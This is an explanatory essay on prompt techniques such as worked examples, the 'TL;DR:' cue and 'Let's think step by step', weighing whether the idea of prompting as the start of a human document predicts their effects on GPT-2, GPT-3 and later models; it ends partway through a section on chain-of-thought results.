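# Prompting tricks that work because of training-text context

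## What does it mean to write a prompt as the start of a document?

A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model, and the model's reply continues that text. The wording of a prompt can change how often the reply is right. From 2019 onwards, users and researchers collected small additions that seemed to help: a few solved examples of the task, the sentence "Let's think step by step", a statement that the answer comes from an expert, or a sign that the text belongs to a good document, such as a high rating or a respected source.

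People often explained all of these tricks the same way. The model learned from human writing, so a user should write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they want. This is a testable guess about human text. If it is the whole explanation, adding text to a prompt should help only where human documents containing that text tend to continue with better answers.

### Three kinds of model

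A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To train it, a developer feeds it real documents and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Nobody has to label the documents, because the next token is already in the text. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

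A model can learn many tasks by predicting the next word, because varied text contains natural demonstrations of them. OpenAI gave this explanation in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) for GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word in 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, prints some of these demonstrations. One web page quotes a Canadian election candidate who wrote in French "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and then gives the English, "Lie lie and something will always remain." A model that predicts the English half well has learned a little translation, although nobody set it that task.

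*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and moves on to a worked solution. To continue such a page correctly, a model needs some way of doing long multiplication. A model trained only to continue documents is called a *base model*.

An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model further trained to follow requests and answer as an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. In a sense the model still continues a document, because the user's request fills one turn of a dialogue and the model writes the next. Even without this training, a base model can act as a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues recall an early version from 2021 that placed fourteen helpful conversations before the user's question. By their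 account, the later training refines the Assistant's character and leaves this basic arrangement in place, though they are unsure how complete the account is. Anthropic, the company behind this work, tells general readers that they are in an important sense talking to a character in a story that the AI generates.

A *reasoning model* has had further training, largely by reinforcement learning (training by reward), which leads it to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

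The guess about human text came from work with base models, such as GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. Most people who use a language model today use one of the other two kinds, so a result from 2020 or 2021 is evidence about a type of system they may never have used.

### The continuation heuristic

After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside testers in mid-2020, users soon found that rewording a prompt could make the model behave quite differently. One piece of advice from that summer was, roughly, to imagine that a human had already written the text you want, write its likely first few sentences, and let the model continue. For instance, a user who wanted a plain summary of a difficult passage might write that their second-grader had asked them what the passage meant.

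Writing a prompt as the start of a document relies on the *continuation heuristic*, the rule of thumb that a model will continue a prompt the way human text would most plausibly continue. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) first stated it formally in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, noting that such techniques had until then spread mostly through blogs and social media. They argue that because GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in existing text, the function it approximates is "how humans write". They conclude that a person who wants a task done should look for a prompt that a human would complete by doing the task. They found this encouraging because people have spent their whole lives learning how one piece of writing leads to another.

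Reynolds and McDonell also point out that the model's probabilities cover "the ways any person could continue that prompt", including people who misunderstood it, were joking or were writing something else. They describe GPT-3 as resembling a superposition of authors, rather than one person who reads the prompt and answers it.

Their example is a prompt that consists of the words "Translate French to English:" and then a French sentence. The most common failure was a second French sentence, because many documents that contain one French sentence continue in French. Adding a new line after the sentence makes a translation more likely. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" or putting the sentence in quotation marks also helps, although a French passage can contain quotations too. The most reliable version puts the label "French:" before the sentence and ends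 with the label "English:", because almost any document would continue from there with a translation. In their translation tests, GPT-3 sometimes produced blanks or underscores, as on a worksheet for students to fill in.

A good prompt has to fit the continuation the user wants and fit poorly with the ones they don't want. A *cue* helps with this. It consists of words added to a prompt that give evidence about the kind of document the prompt belongs to. "English:" is a cue, and so is a remark that the author is a professor, if professors' documents differ from other people's.

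The word "plausibly" matters in the heuristic because next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including what they got wrong. A question in the style of a careless forum post may get a careless answer even from a model that could have produced a better one. All four tricks were supposed to close this gap between what the model can do and what the prompt makes likely. The size of the gap also depends on the corpus. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that its training text covered heavily, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical or esoteric ones. A cue is of little use if it points to documents that are rare in the training text.

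### The "TL;DR:" prompt

The clearest early example predates GPT-3. People on the internet write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of a long post. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from a standard collection, had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens after each one, and kept the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary.

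GPT-2 averaged 21.4 points with the cue and 15.0 without it. The model and the articles were the same in both cases, so those few characters account for the whole difference. Without the cue, the model probably continued the news story, since that was the most plausible text to come next, and three sentences of continued story make a poor summary.

The cue made GPT-2 attempt a summary but didn't make it any better at summarizing. Its score of 21.4 is bad, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and well below the 31.6 for the article's first three sentences. The output looked like a summary, but it relied too much on the end of the article and confused details such as how many cars were in a crash.

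In the same paper, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a document, a conversation about it, and then the label "A:", where a human transcript would continue with an answer. GPT-2 scored 55 on a test where people score 89, and it matched or beat three of four comparison systems. Those systems had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers from the test, while GPT-2 had not. However, GPT-2 often relied on a crude shortcut, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.

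### A formula for what a cue does

Most of this reasoning fits into one line of probability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, imagine that the author of each training document first settles on a hidden "concept" and then writes text that suits it. Their example is the short encyclopaedia biography, which tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model can't see the concept. To predict well it has to infer the concept from the text so far, and then predict what a document of that sort would contain next. Xie and colleagues developed this to explain worked examples, but the idea covers any cue. In a simplified form, with *k* standing for a type of document:

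P(answer | question, cue) = Σₖ P(k | question, cue) × P(answer | question, k)

The probability of an answer is a sum over types of document. For each type, the probability that the prompt comes from such a document is multiplied by the probability of the answer in such a document. The cue appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the answer only by making some types of document more probable and others less so.

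That restriction is a strong assumption. In Xie and colleagues' own equation, the second factor depends on the whole prompt as well as on the concept. Dropping the cue from that factor assumes that once a reader knows the type of document, the cue gives no further information about the answer.

Suppose there are two types of document. Careful ones make up 20% of the places where the question might appear, and their answers are right 90% of the time. Careless ones make up the other 80% and are right 40% of the time. With no cue, a model that reproduces this mixture is right

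0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

or half the time. Now add a cue that is six times as likely to appear in a careful document as in a careless one. The odds of careful to careless were 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies them by six, which gives 6 to 4, so the careful share is now 60%. Accuracy becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

A few words produce a large gain of twenty points without requiring any new ability in the model. Strengthening the cue further adds less and less, as the table shows.

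| How likely the cue is in careful documents, compared with careless ones | Careful share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth as likely | 4% | 42% |
| Equally likely | 20% | 50% |
| 6 times | 60% | 70% |
| 16 times | 80% | 80% |
| 36 times | 90% | 85% |
| 196 times | 98% | 89% |

No cue of this kind can raise accuracy above 90%, because the careful documents are right 90% of the time, and a cue that suggests a careless author can't lower it below 40%. The gain also depends on where the model starts. A model has less to gain if further training has already made careful answers its default, which matters a good deal for instruction-tuned models.

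The ceiling makes the formula testable. If a phrase improves a model's performance beyond what the careful documents could explain, then the phrase is doing more than picking out a type of document. The most likely example is a phrase that makes the model write out intermediate steps. Those steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, and writing them gives it more computation before it answers. The phrase then affects the second factor too, so the sum no longer holds.

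The percentages apply when a program samples answers in proportion to their probability. A program that always takes the most likely answer will change its output only on questions where the cue changes which answer is most likely. The formula also assumes that the model has learned the mixture correctly. Xie and colleagues assume that their model fits its training distribution exactly, but Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 still underfitted its training text. In practice, then, the quality of the answers is limited by how well the model imitates careful writing, and the imitation may be much worse than careful writing itself.

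### Do documents come in careful and careless kinds?

The numbers in the example are invented, but researchers have done some testing of the idea that accurate writers form a recognisable group. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, and that a model infers from the context which sort of source it is dealing with.

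Joshi and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from a made-up arithmetic in which each operator has a true meaning and a false one. A symbol might truly mean addition and falsely mean subtraction, for example. Two simulated authors used the true meaning between 80% and 100% of the time on every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on the equations, each labeled with its author. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's next answer would be truthful, even for operators the classifier had not trained on. In another version of the data, each author was right about a different set of operators, so no group was generally reliable, and prediction became harder.

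Given that result, a cue of reliability will carry over to a new question only if people who are right about one thing tend to be right about others and their reliability shows in how they write.

The evidence from a full-sized model is more mixed. It is also less direct, because the model, Alpaca, is instruction-tuned. A classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only its activations before it began to answer. Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its truthfulness on other, factually unrelated questions from the same test rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not raise it, which counts against the idea that Alpaca merely needed practice at answering questions.

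But many questions in that test contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct reply, so a model could improve by learning to answer "no". On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of plus or minus about ten points, while untruthful training still lowered it to 31%. Alpaca seems to have been much easier to push towards the careless authors than towards the careful ones.

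### Three tests for an advance prediction

The mixture formula leaves so much open that someone who already knows a result can usually find a document type to explain it. They can say that a helpful phrase pointed to better documents, and that an unhelpful one perhaps pointed to advertisements or schoolwork. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) allows any hidden information that helps to count as the "concept", and it lists as unsolved both how a model acquires its concepts in training and how a prompt locates the right one.

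The remedy is to ask whether anyone could have called the result beforehand. An advance prediction worth the name should pass three tests.

First, somebody must have written the claim down before the measurement, in a form that could have turned out wrong. This is hard to judge when a paper presents a hypothesis and its confirmation together, even if it was written in good faith.

The claim must also come from facts about human text, such as what usually follows a phrase in real documents. Someone who tries thirty prompts, keeps the best and then notices that it sounds like a textbook has learned something about the model but hasn't predicted anything. This is a demanding test for the early advice. Reynolds and McDonell write that their experience came mainly from interacting with GPT-3, and they call their paper exploratory.

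Finally, at least one rival account must have predicted a different result. If the continuation heuristic and its rivals all predict that a phrase will help, finding that it helps favours none of them. The usual rival explanations are that the phrase gives the model more computation, that it only sets the format of the reply, and that further training taught the model to follow such requests.

"TL;DR:" meets this standard fairly well. Its derivation from human text is direct, since people do put those letters in front of summaries. It is less clear that the prediction came before the result, because Radford and colleagues state their general hypothesis, that a large enough model will learn to infer and perform tasks demonstrated in text, in the same paper that reports the scores. They were also surprised that GPT-2 could translate French into English, even weakly, because they had removed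 non-English pages from the training text and left only about 10MB of French. Knowing what was in the corpus had not let them predict how much the model would learn from it.

If GPT-2 had learned only to continue text in the same vein, it would have carried on with the news article with or without "TL;DR:", so the six-point drop when the string was removed is evidence against that explanation. The drop is still consistent with the possibility that any interruption at the end of an article would have stopped GPT-2 from continuing it. Testing that would have required a run with an unrelated string in place of "TL;DR:".

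## Why do worked examples in a prompt help?

A worked example is a solved case of the task that the user puts in the prompt before the new case. In a translation task, it could be a French sentence followed by its English translation. A prompt with several worked examples is called *few-shot*, and a prompt with none is called *zero-shot*.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized worked examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on more than two dozen sets of problems with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100. They changed only the prompt between conditions, not the model's parameters.

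On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Its French-to-English translation improved far more, from 21.2 BLEU with no examples to 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translation, with a penalty for being too short. On a set of hard school science questions, examples made almost no difference, and GPT-3 got 51.4% right without them and 51.5% with many. A good explanation should account for both the large gains and the cases where examples barely help.

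### Learning a task or identifying it

Worked examples may help because the model learns the task from them. Alternatively, the model may already be able to do the task, and the examples only show which task it is and what an answer should look like. Reynolds and McDonell call this second process "task location".

The French result supports task location. A single pair of sentences raised GPT-3's score by more than 12 points. One pair is too little to teach French, so nearly all of the French that GPT-3 used must have come from its training text.

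Brown and colleagues are often credited with the learning account because of their paper's title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", although they are uncertain whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognizes tasks from training. They expect the answer to vary by task. They agree that GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, and their best candidates for real learning from the prompt are odd exercises such as unscrambling "alaok" into "koala". When they checked the training text for overlaps with these word puzzles, they found mostly palindromes and trivial pairs such as "kayak = kayak". So GPT-3 probably hadn't memorized the answers, although it could still have seen plenty of other word games.

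The continuation heuristic fits with task location. If a document contains ten French sentences, each followed by its English translation, and then an eleventh French sentence, almost any author would write its translation next. Reynolds and McDonell say that repeating one operation on different inputs is a common pattern in natural language. If the examples only identify the task, a short label that identifies it equally well should work as a replacement.

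### The French-to-English test

Reynolds and McDonell tested this on Babbage and Curie, two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models. They compared BLEU scores for the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper with scores for the plain "French:" and "English:" labels.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, one example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
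| GPT-3 paper's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On Curie, a prompt with two plain labels and no examples scored more than five points higher than one with ten examples in the original format. Adding ten examples to the plain labels raised the score by another tenth of a point. Task location predicts these results, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that the examples were teaching Curie to translate.

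The plain prompt beat the ten-example one on Curie but lost on Babbage, 23.5 to 25.1, though Reynolds and McDonell say without qualification that the plain prompt won. They tested only one task, citing limits of time and money, and they couldn't reproduce the published scores. With one example, they got 24.1 on Curie, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model they took Curie to be. They suggest that OpenAI had changed its service or used settings they didn't know about.

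Reynolds and McDonell may also have misidentified the models. OpenAI didn't publish the sizes of Babbage and Curie, and they inferred 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, give 1.3 and 6.7 billion instead. Even that wouldn't explain the whole gap, since OpenAI's published one-example score for its 6.7-billion-parameter model was 31.6. The comparison between prompts still holds, because each column of the table uses a single model.

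The strangest result is that adding one example lowered the plain prompt's score by about five and a half points on both models. From the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the models were using the example's meaning when they translated the new sentence, as if both belonged to one continuing story. This is a sensible way to read most documents, since consecutive French sentences on a web page usually concern the same subject. A single example does little to indicate that the next sentence is unrelated. Ten unrelated examples make a continuing story much less likely.

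In the GPT-3 paper's format, by contrast, one example helped both models, plausibly because it clarified the task. Without it, the models often produced more French or blanks instead of a translation. The plain labels already made the task mostly clear, so adding an example there had only its side effect.

I wouldn't count the continuing story as a success for the heuristic, though.

Reynolds and McDonell proposed this explanation after they had seen the outputs. They made one advance prediction, that if the cases where the model never attempted a translation were removed, the scores with no examples and with 64 examples would be similar or even equal, and the score with one example would be clearly worse than both. They left that analysis to others.

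### Examples as evidence about the document

Xie and colleagues' theory, which supplied the mixture formula for cues, gives a more exact version of task location. Each example is evidence about which hidden type of document the prompt comes from, and the evidence multiplies. In simplified form, with *R* for how many times likelier a typical example is in the intended type of document than in a rival type:

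odds of intended type after *n* examples = odds before × *R*ⁿ

Suppose a prompt could belong to either a continuing story or a list of translations. The story is nine times as probable at first, but each example is three times as likely to appear in the list as in the story. The probability of the list rises to 25% after one example, 50% after two, and 90% after four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one example can have little effect while ten leave almost no doubt.

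The complication is that a few-shot prompt is an odd document. Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every join between examples is therefore improbable text, and it can mislead the model about what sort of document this is. Xie and colleagues prove that the model will still settle on the right type, given enough examples, if for every rival type

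Σⱼ KLⱼ > ε(start) + ε(separator)

The left side adds up, token by token, how strongly an average example favors the intended type over the rival. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The right side is the most that the unnatural start of an example and the separator between examples can mislead the model. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they have more tokens. The question's tokens count as well as the answer's, so even the questions should help.

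To test this, Xie and colleagues trained small models on an invented language. They wrote five sets of rules for which token tends to follow which, then generated 1,000 documents that each followed one set, about 10 million tokens in total. The training data contained no few-shot prompts, but the models' accuracy on such prompts rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicted.

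Extra examples didn't help when every training document followed the same set of rules, or when the training text contained every possible transition at random. The models also failed to pick up the rules in prompts that followed rules from outside the original five. In this small setup, the models could use examples to select something they had already learned, but not to learn anything new.

Xie and colleagues also found settings where the model did better with no examples than with a few, though accuracy recovered as they added more. They suspect that the prompt's odd structure distracts the model at first. That would also explain the drop in Reynolds and McDonell's test, without assuming that the model read the examples as a story.

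It is unclear how far this carries over to GPT-3. Larger models used examples better even when their error on held-out text was the same. With 16 layers instead of 12, for instance, accuracy rose from 81% to 85%. The theory assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly, so it can't explain that difference.

### What happens when the answers are wrong?

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong answers in those examples should badly hurt its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave each model 16 examples, and in one condition they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative".

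The change lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, which ranged from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-3. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a smaller set of tests, examples whose labels were all wrong still beat no examples.

Min and colleagues then took the examples apart to see what did matter:

- When they swapped the questions for random sentences from elsewhere, performance usually fell by another 3 to 16 points.
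- When they swapped the labels for random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label from the question. It barely moved under an alternative method that scores how well each label predicts the question.
- When they broke up the pairing, by listing questions without labels or labels without questions, the examples did about as well as none, or worse.

So the models got the format, the set of possible answers and the kind of text from the examples, and the rule itself mostly from training. This strongly supports task location. It also bears out Xie and colleagues' claim, published some months earlier, that the questions in the examples carry information of their own.

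Even when examples were mislabeled, the models mostly gave correct labels. They identified the task but ignored the quality of the work. This result counts against the continuation heuristic in its simple form. If half the labels on a page of film reviews are wrong, someone continuing the page faithfully would have to choose the next label by coin toss. The mixture formula also suggests that mislabeled examples ought to make careless answers more likely, because they are evidence of a careless author.

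Even then, some results suggested that labels sometimes matter. In the worst case, GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when the examples had random labels. Min and colleagues also acknowledge a later paper by Kim and colleagues, which found that systematically reversing the labels substantially lowers classification performance.

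### Larger models follow reversed labels

Reversed labels can show whether a model would follow a rule in its examples, which random labels can't do because they contain no rule. Wei and colleagues gave models 16 positive and 16 negative reviews with every label swapped, and did the same for other two-way tasks. They still scored the models against the true answers, so a model that follows the examples falls below 50%, while one that ignores them keeps its usual score.

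When the labels in the examples were reversed, the accuracy of small models stayed roughly the same. The original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing. The largest models in other families fell well below that level, and text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the reversed labels perfectly, so the usual meaning of the words still had some influence on its answers.

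These results fit with Min and colleagues' better than they first appear to. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues group with the small models because it behaves like them here. Min and colleagues' finding about worked examples was therefore partly specific to the models of the time.

The heuristic correctly predicts this result, at least for large models, because a document that consistently uses "negative" for praise will presumably keep doing so. The learning account predicts the same result, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. It does suggest that the heuristic describes a model that imitates documents well, and that many of the models people first applied it to didn't imitate them well enough.

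Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones, "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy a lot in small models but very little in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did no better than chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but did much better with 540 billion. This is a modest kind of learning, because a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to work out which of them "foo" stands for. In a harder version, the model had to label lists of numbers "foo" or "bar" by a hidden rule based on a weighted sum. Large enough models managed that too, and it's much less obvious which familiar kind of document they could have been continuing.

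Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following reversed labels. When all the labels were reversed, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made the model rely more on what words normally mean. But that conclusion rests on one family of models, and text-davinci-002 readily followed reversed labels even though it belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned line.

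*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) returns to small models and compares correct labels with systematically permuted ones, including a three-way rotation for questions about whether one sentence implies another. Its full title states its conclusion, that small models "cannot flip their labels".

### Order and punctuation

The order of the examples in a prompt can matter a great deal. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same four examples. They note that other researchers had seen similar behavior in GPT-3. If examples were independent pieces of evidence, their order wouldn't matter, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

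Authors put things in order for a purpose, which is a general reason to expect the order of examples to have some effect. Textbook exercises get harder, stories move forward in time, and a list with four positive reviews followed by four negative ones looks sorted, so the next review is probably negative too. Someone could have predicted from this that sorted examples would bias the answer.

Human conventions about order are a poor explanation for Xie and colleagues' result, however, because no human wrote their training text. Their documents had no exercises, stories or sorted lists, and order still mattered. They also ran this test on their smallest Transformer (the kind of network behind GPT-3), which was far from a perfect predictor of its training text, so some of the sensitivity to order may be the model's error. Even where human conventions apply, they rarely help predict which of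 24 orders will be best.

The heuristic is more promising for punctuation and layout, which differ between kinds of document. Xie and colleagues' proof requires the assumption that the separator between examples is not much more common in one type of document than in another. A line break is fairly safe, but a separator that looked like part of an example could hurt performance. The surrounding format can matter a lot. In the translation test, with ten examples each, Curie scored 33.4 with the plain labels and 27.9 with the GPT-3 paper's format. But Babbage scored slightly lower with the plain labels, 24.1 against 25.1, and no fact about French and English documents explains why the better format depends on the model.

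### Examples in the models of 2025

On problems where a newer model already knows what to do, examples seem to add little. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong models usually did no better with eight examples of written-out reasoning than with none, and sometimes did worse. Choosing the examples more cleverly or changing their number rarely helped. The paper's explanation is that the examples mainly align the output format. This is still task location, but the model has already done most of it without the examples.

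*LogiNumSynth* (2025) supports the same conclusion for difficult problems that mix logic and arithmetic. Across six models, adding up to five examples sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, with no consistent trend.

On other tasks, examples can still help or hurt a lot. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. On one part of the test, sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's score from 52.17% to 73.52%, while examples caused a notable drop for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. GPT-4o might have learned something about the images, or only what kind of answer to give. Repeating the test with scrambled answers in the examples, the method Min and colleagues used, would help distinguish between these explanations.

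The clearest evidence that models can still learn from examples comes from tasks whose rules are in the prompt but not in the training text. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model only solved problems to infer the change from. With no examples, models scored around 20%, the share of problems where the ordinary answer was still right. GPT-5 and its smaller version GPT-5 nano, both reasoning models, improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then leveled off. Two small Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement with any number of examples. The researchers suspect the GPT-5 models improved because they could work through the new rules in writing before answering, but they haven't tested this in depth.

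## How much does "Let's think step by step" help, and in which models?

Before reasoning models existed, users found that GPT-3 solved more problems when it wrote out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. Users can prompt this either by giving worked examples that include the reasoning or, more simply, by adding one sentence such as "Let's think step by step", with no examples.

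### What was on record before the measurement

Step-by-step prompting started with dialogues. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *NN Inner Monologue*, early GPT-3 users noticed in July 2020 that it failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication. They could get it to solve them by writing a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem in steps. Many did this in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

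Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, printed one of these conversations at length. He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by handling one number and then repeating the process on the rest. GPT-3's first plan included taking an item from an empty list, and he had to correct this in the conversation. He then split the job between two running copies of the model. One removed the first number from the list and the other kept the running total. They added 9, 3, 4 and 5 and got 21, after he made the model try again twice.

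GPT-3 made a lot of mistakes. It wrote that 0 plus 4 is 5, and after a lesson on carrying digits it gave the sum of 115 and 23 as 1241. Robertson corrected the errors and chose how to divide the work into steps. His dialogues are decent evidence that GPT-3 could handle small steps with help, but not that it could find the steps by itself.

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell proposed prompting a model to work through problems without a human guiding it. They argued that a model that must answer in the first token of its reply has only a single pass of computation, like a student without scratch paper. They thought that GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems, so a general-purpose phrase could often trigger one. One of their suggestions was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also warned that the reasoning has to come before the answer,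 because otherwise the model will only rationalize an answer it has already given.

They did not measure whether the sentence worked, and their own examples are discouraging. In the first, GPT-3 had to find *f*(*f*(3)), where *f*(*x*) is *x* times *x*. The right answer is 81, since *f*(3) is 9 and 9 times 9 is 81. GPT-3 correctly wrote that *f*(3) is 9 but concluded that the answer was 27. The paper prints this output without noting the error.

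The second example was an analogy question from the SAT, the American college entrance test. GPT-3 had to find the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". It laid out a sensible four-step procedure but chose "invalid" and "malady" when it carried it out. The right pair is "fledgling" and "experience", because a fledgling lacks experience just as a braggart lacks modesty.

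### Was this an advance prediction?

Reynolds and McDonell published their claim more than a year before anyone tested their sentence on a large set of problems, and the claim could easily have turned out wrong. They claimed only that the sentence would improve results, without estimating by how much or in which models. They did have some evidence, since they cite the 2020 dialogues as demonstrations that breaking a problem into steps works.

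It does worse on the requirement that the claim come from facts about human text. The main argument was about how much computation fits into one token. The argument from human text was that people use scratch paper and that GPT-3 had learned procedures from their writing, which is plausible but general. Nobody had checked how documents continue after a sentence like "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

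*NN Inner Monologue* states that users found the trick by experiment and that nobody predicted it. It adds that writing that shows all its working is very rare in GPT-3's training text, which would explain why GPT-3 didn't write that way unprompted. A supporter of the continuation heuristic could cite this as evidence, because a phrase that points to a rare kind of document should make a large difference. But someone could just as well have argued in 2020 that such documents were too rare for GPT-3 to have learned much from them.

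The continuation heuristic and its rivals all predict that "Let's think step by step" will help, so the basic result is not evidence for one over the others. Comparisons between phrases and between models are more informative.

### The two-stage test

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of "Let's think step by step" in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their main model was text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, and they prompted it twice for each question.

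The first prompt consisted of "Q:", the question, "A:" and "Let's think step by step." The model then generated up to 128 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the model's output, then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program took the first number in the model's new output as the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the added text was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the program took the first capital letter.

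Kojima and colleagues put the phrase after "A:", so it reads as the first sentence of the answer. This format is closer to the older idea of writing the start of a document. People who type the phrase into a chatbot today usually put it in their own message, as a request.

In the comparison condition, the question was followed immediately by "The answer (arabic numerals) is", so the model had no room to write out its working. The test therefore compares reasoning first with answering immediately. It doesn't show how text-davinci-002 would have replied if the prompt had left the form of the reply open.

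The researchers used twelve sets of problems. The two that matter most for what follows are MultiArith, which has 600 short arithmetic word problems that take more than one step, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 longer ones at grade-school level. The rest covered easier arithmetic, multiple-choice algebra (AQUA-RAT), common sense, dates, the positions of objects after a series of swaps, and two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to join the last letters of four names. In the other, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone.

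The table gives accuracy in percent. Kojima and colleagues ran nearly every test twice, once with an answer line that named the format, as above, and once with just "the answer is".

| Task | Format named: without phrase | Format named: with phrase | Plain line: without phrase | Plain line: with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
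| AQUA-RAT | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| Last letters | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| Dates | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
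| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

With "Let's think step by step", the model solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems instead of 17.7%, and its GSM8K score rose by about 30 points to 40.7%. The GSM8K result beat the 33% that other researchers had reported for a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task. Giving the model eight examples with answers but no reasoning reached only 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples with written-out reasoning reached 48.7%, and combining them with the phrase reached 51.5%.

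The first pair of columns in the table overstates some of the gains. The coin question has two possible answers, so the score of 12.8% without the phrase is far worse than guessing. With the plain answer line, the score without the phrase was 53.8%, about what guessing would give, and the phrase added 34 points rather than 79. StrategyQA also consists of yes-or-no questions, and its gain of 42 points becomes a loss of 2 with the plain line.

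The MultiArith and GSM8K results barely change with the answer line, so I'd trust those. The last-letters task has no second measurement.

### Where the phrase did nothing

The phrase didn't help on the two easiest arithmetic sets, which need only one calculation. It didn't help with common-sense questions either, and on CommonsenseQA it lowered the score by 4 points with one answer line and nearly 9 with the other.

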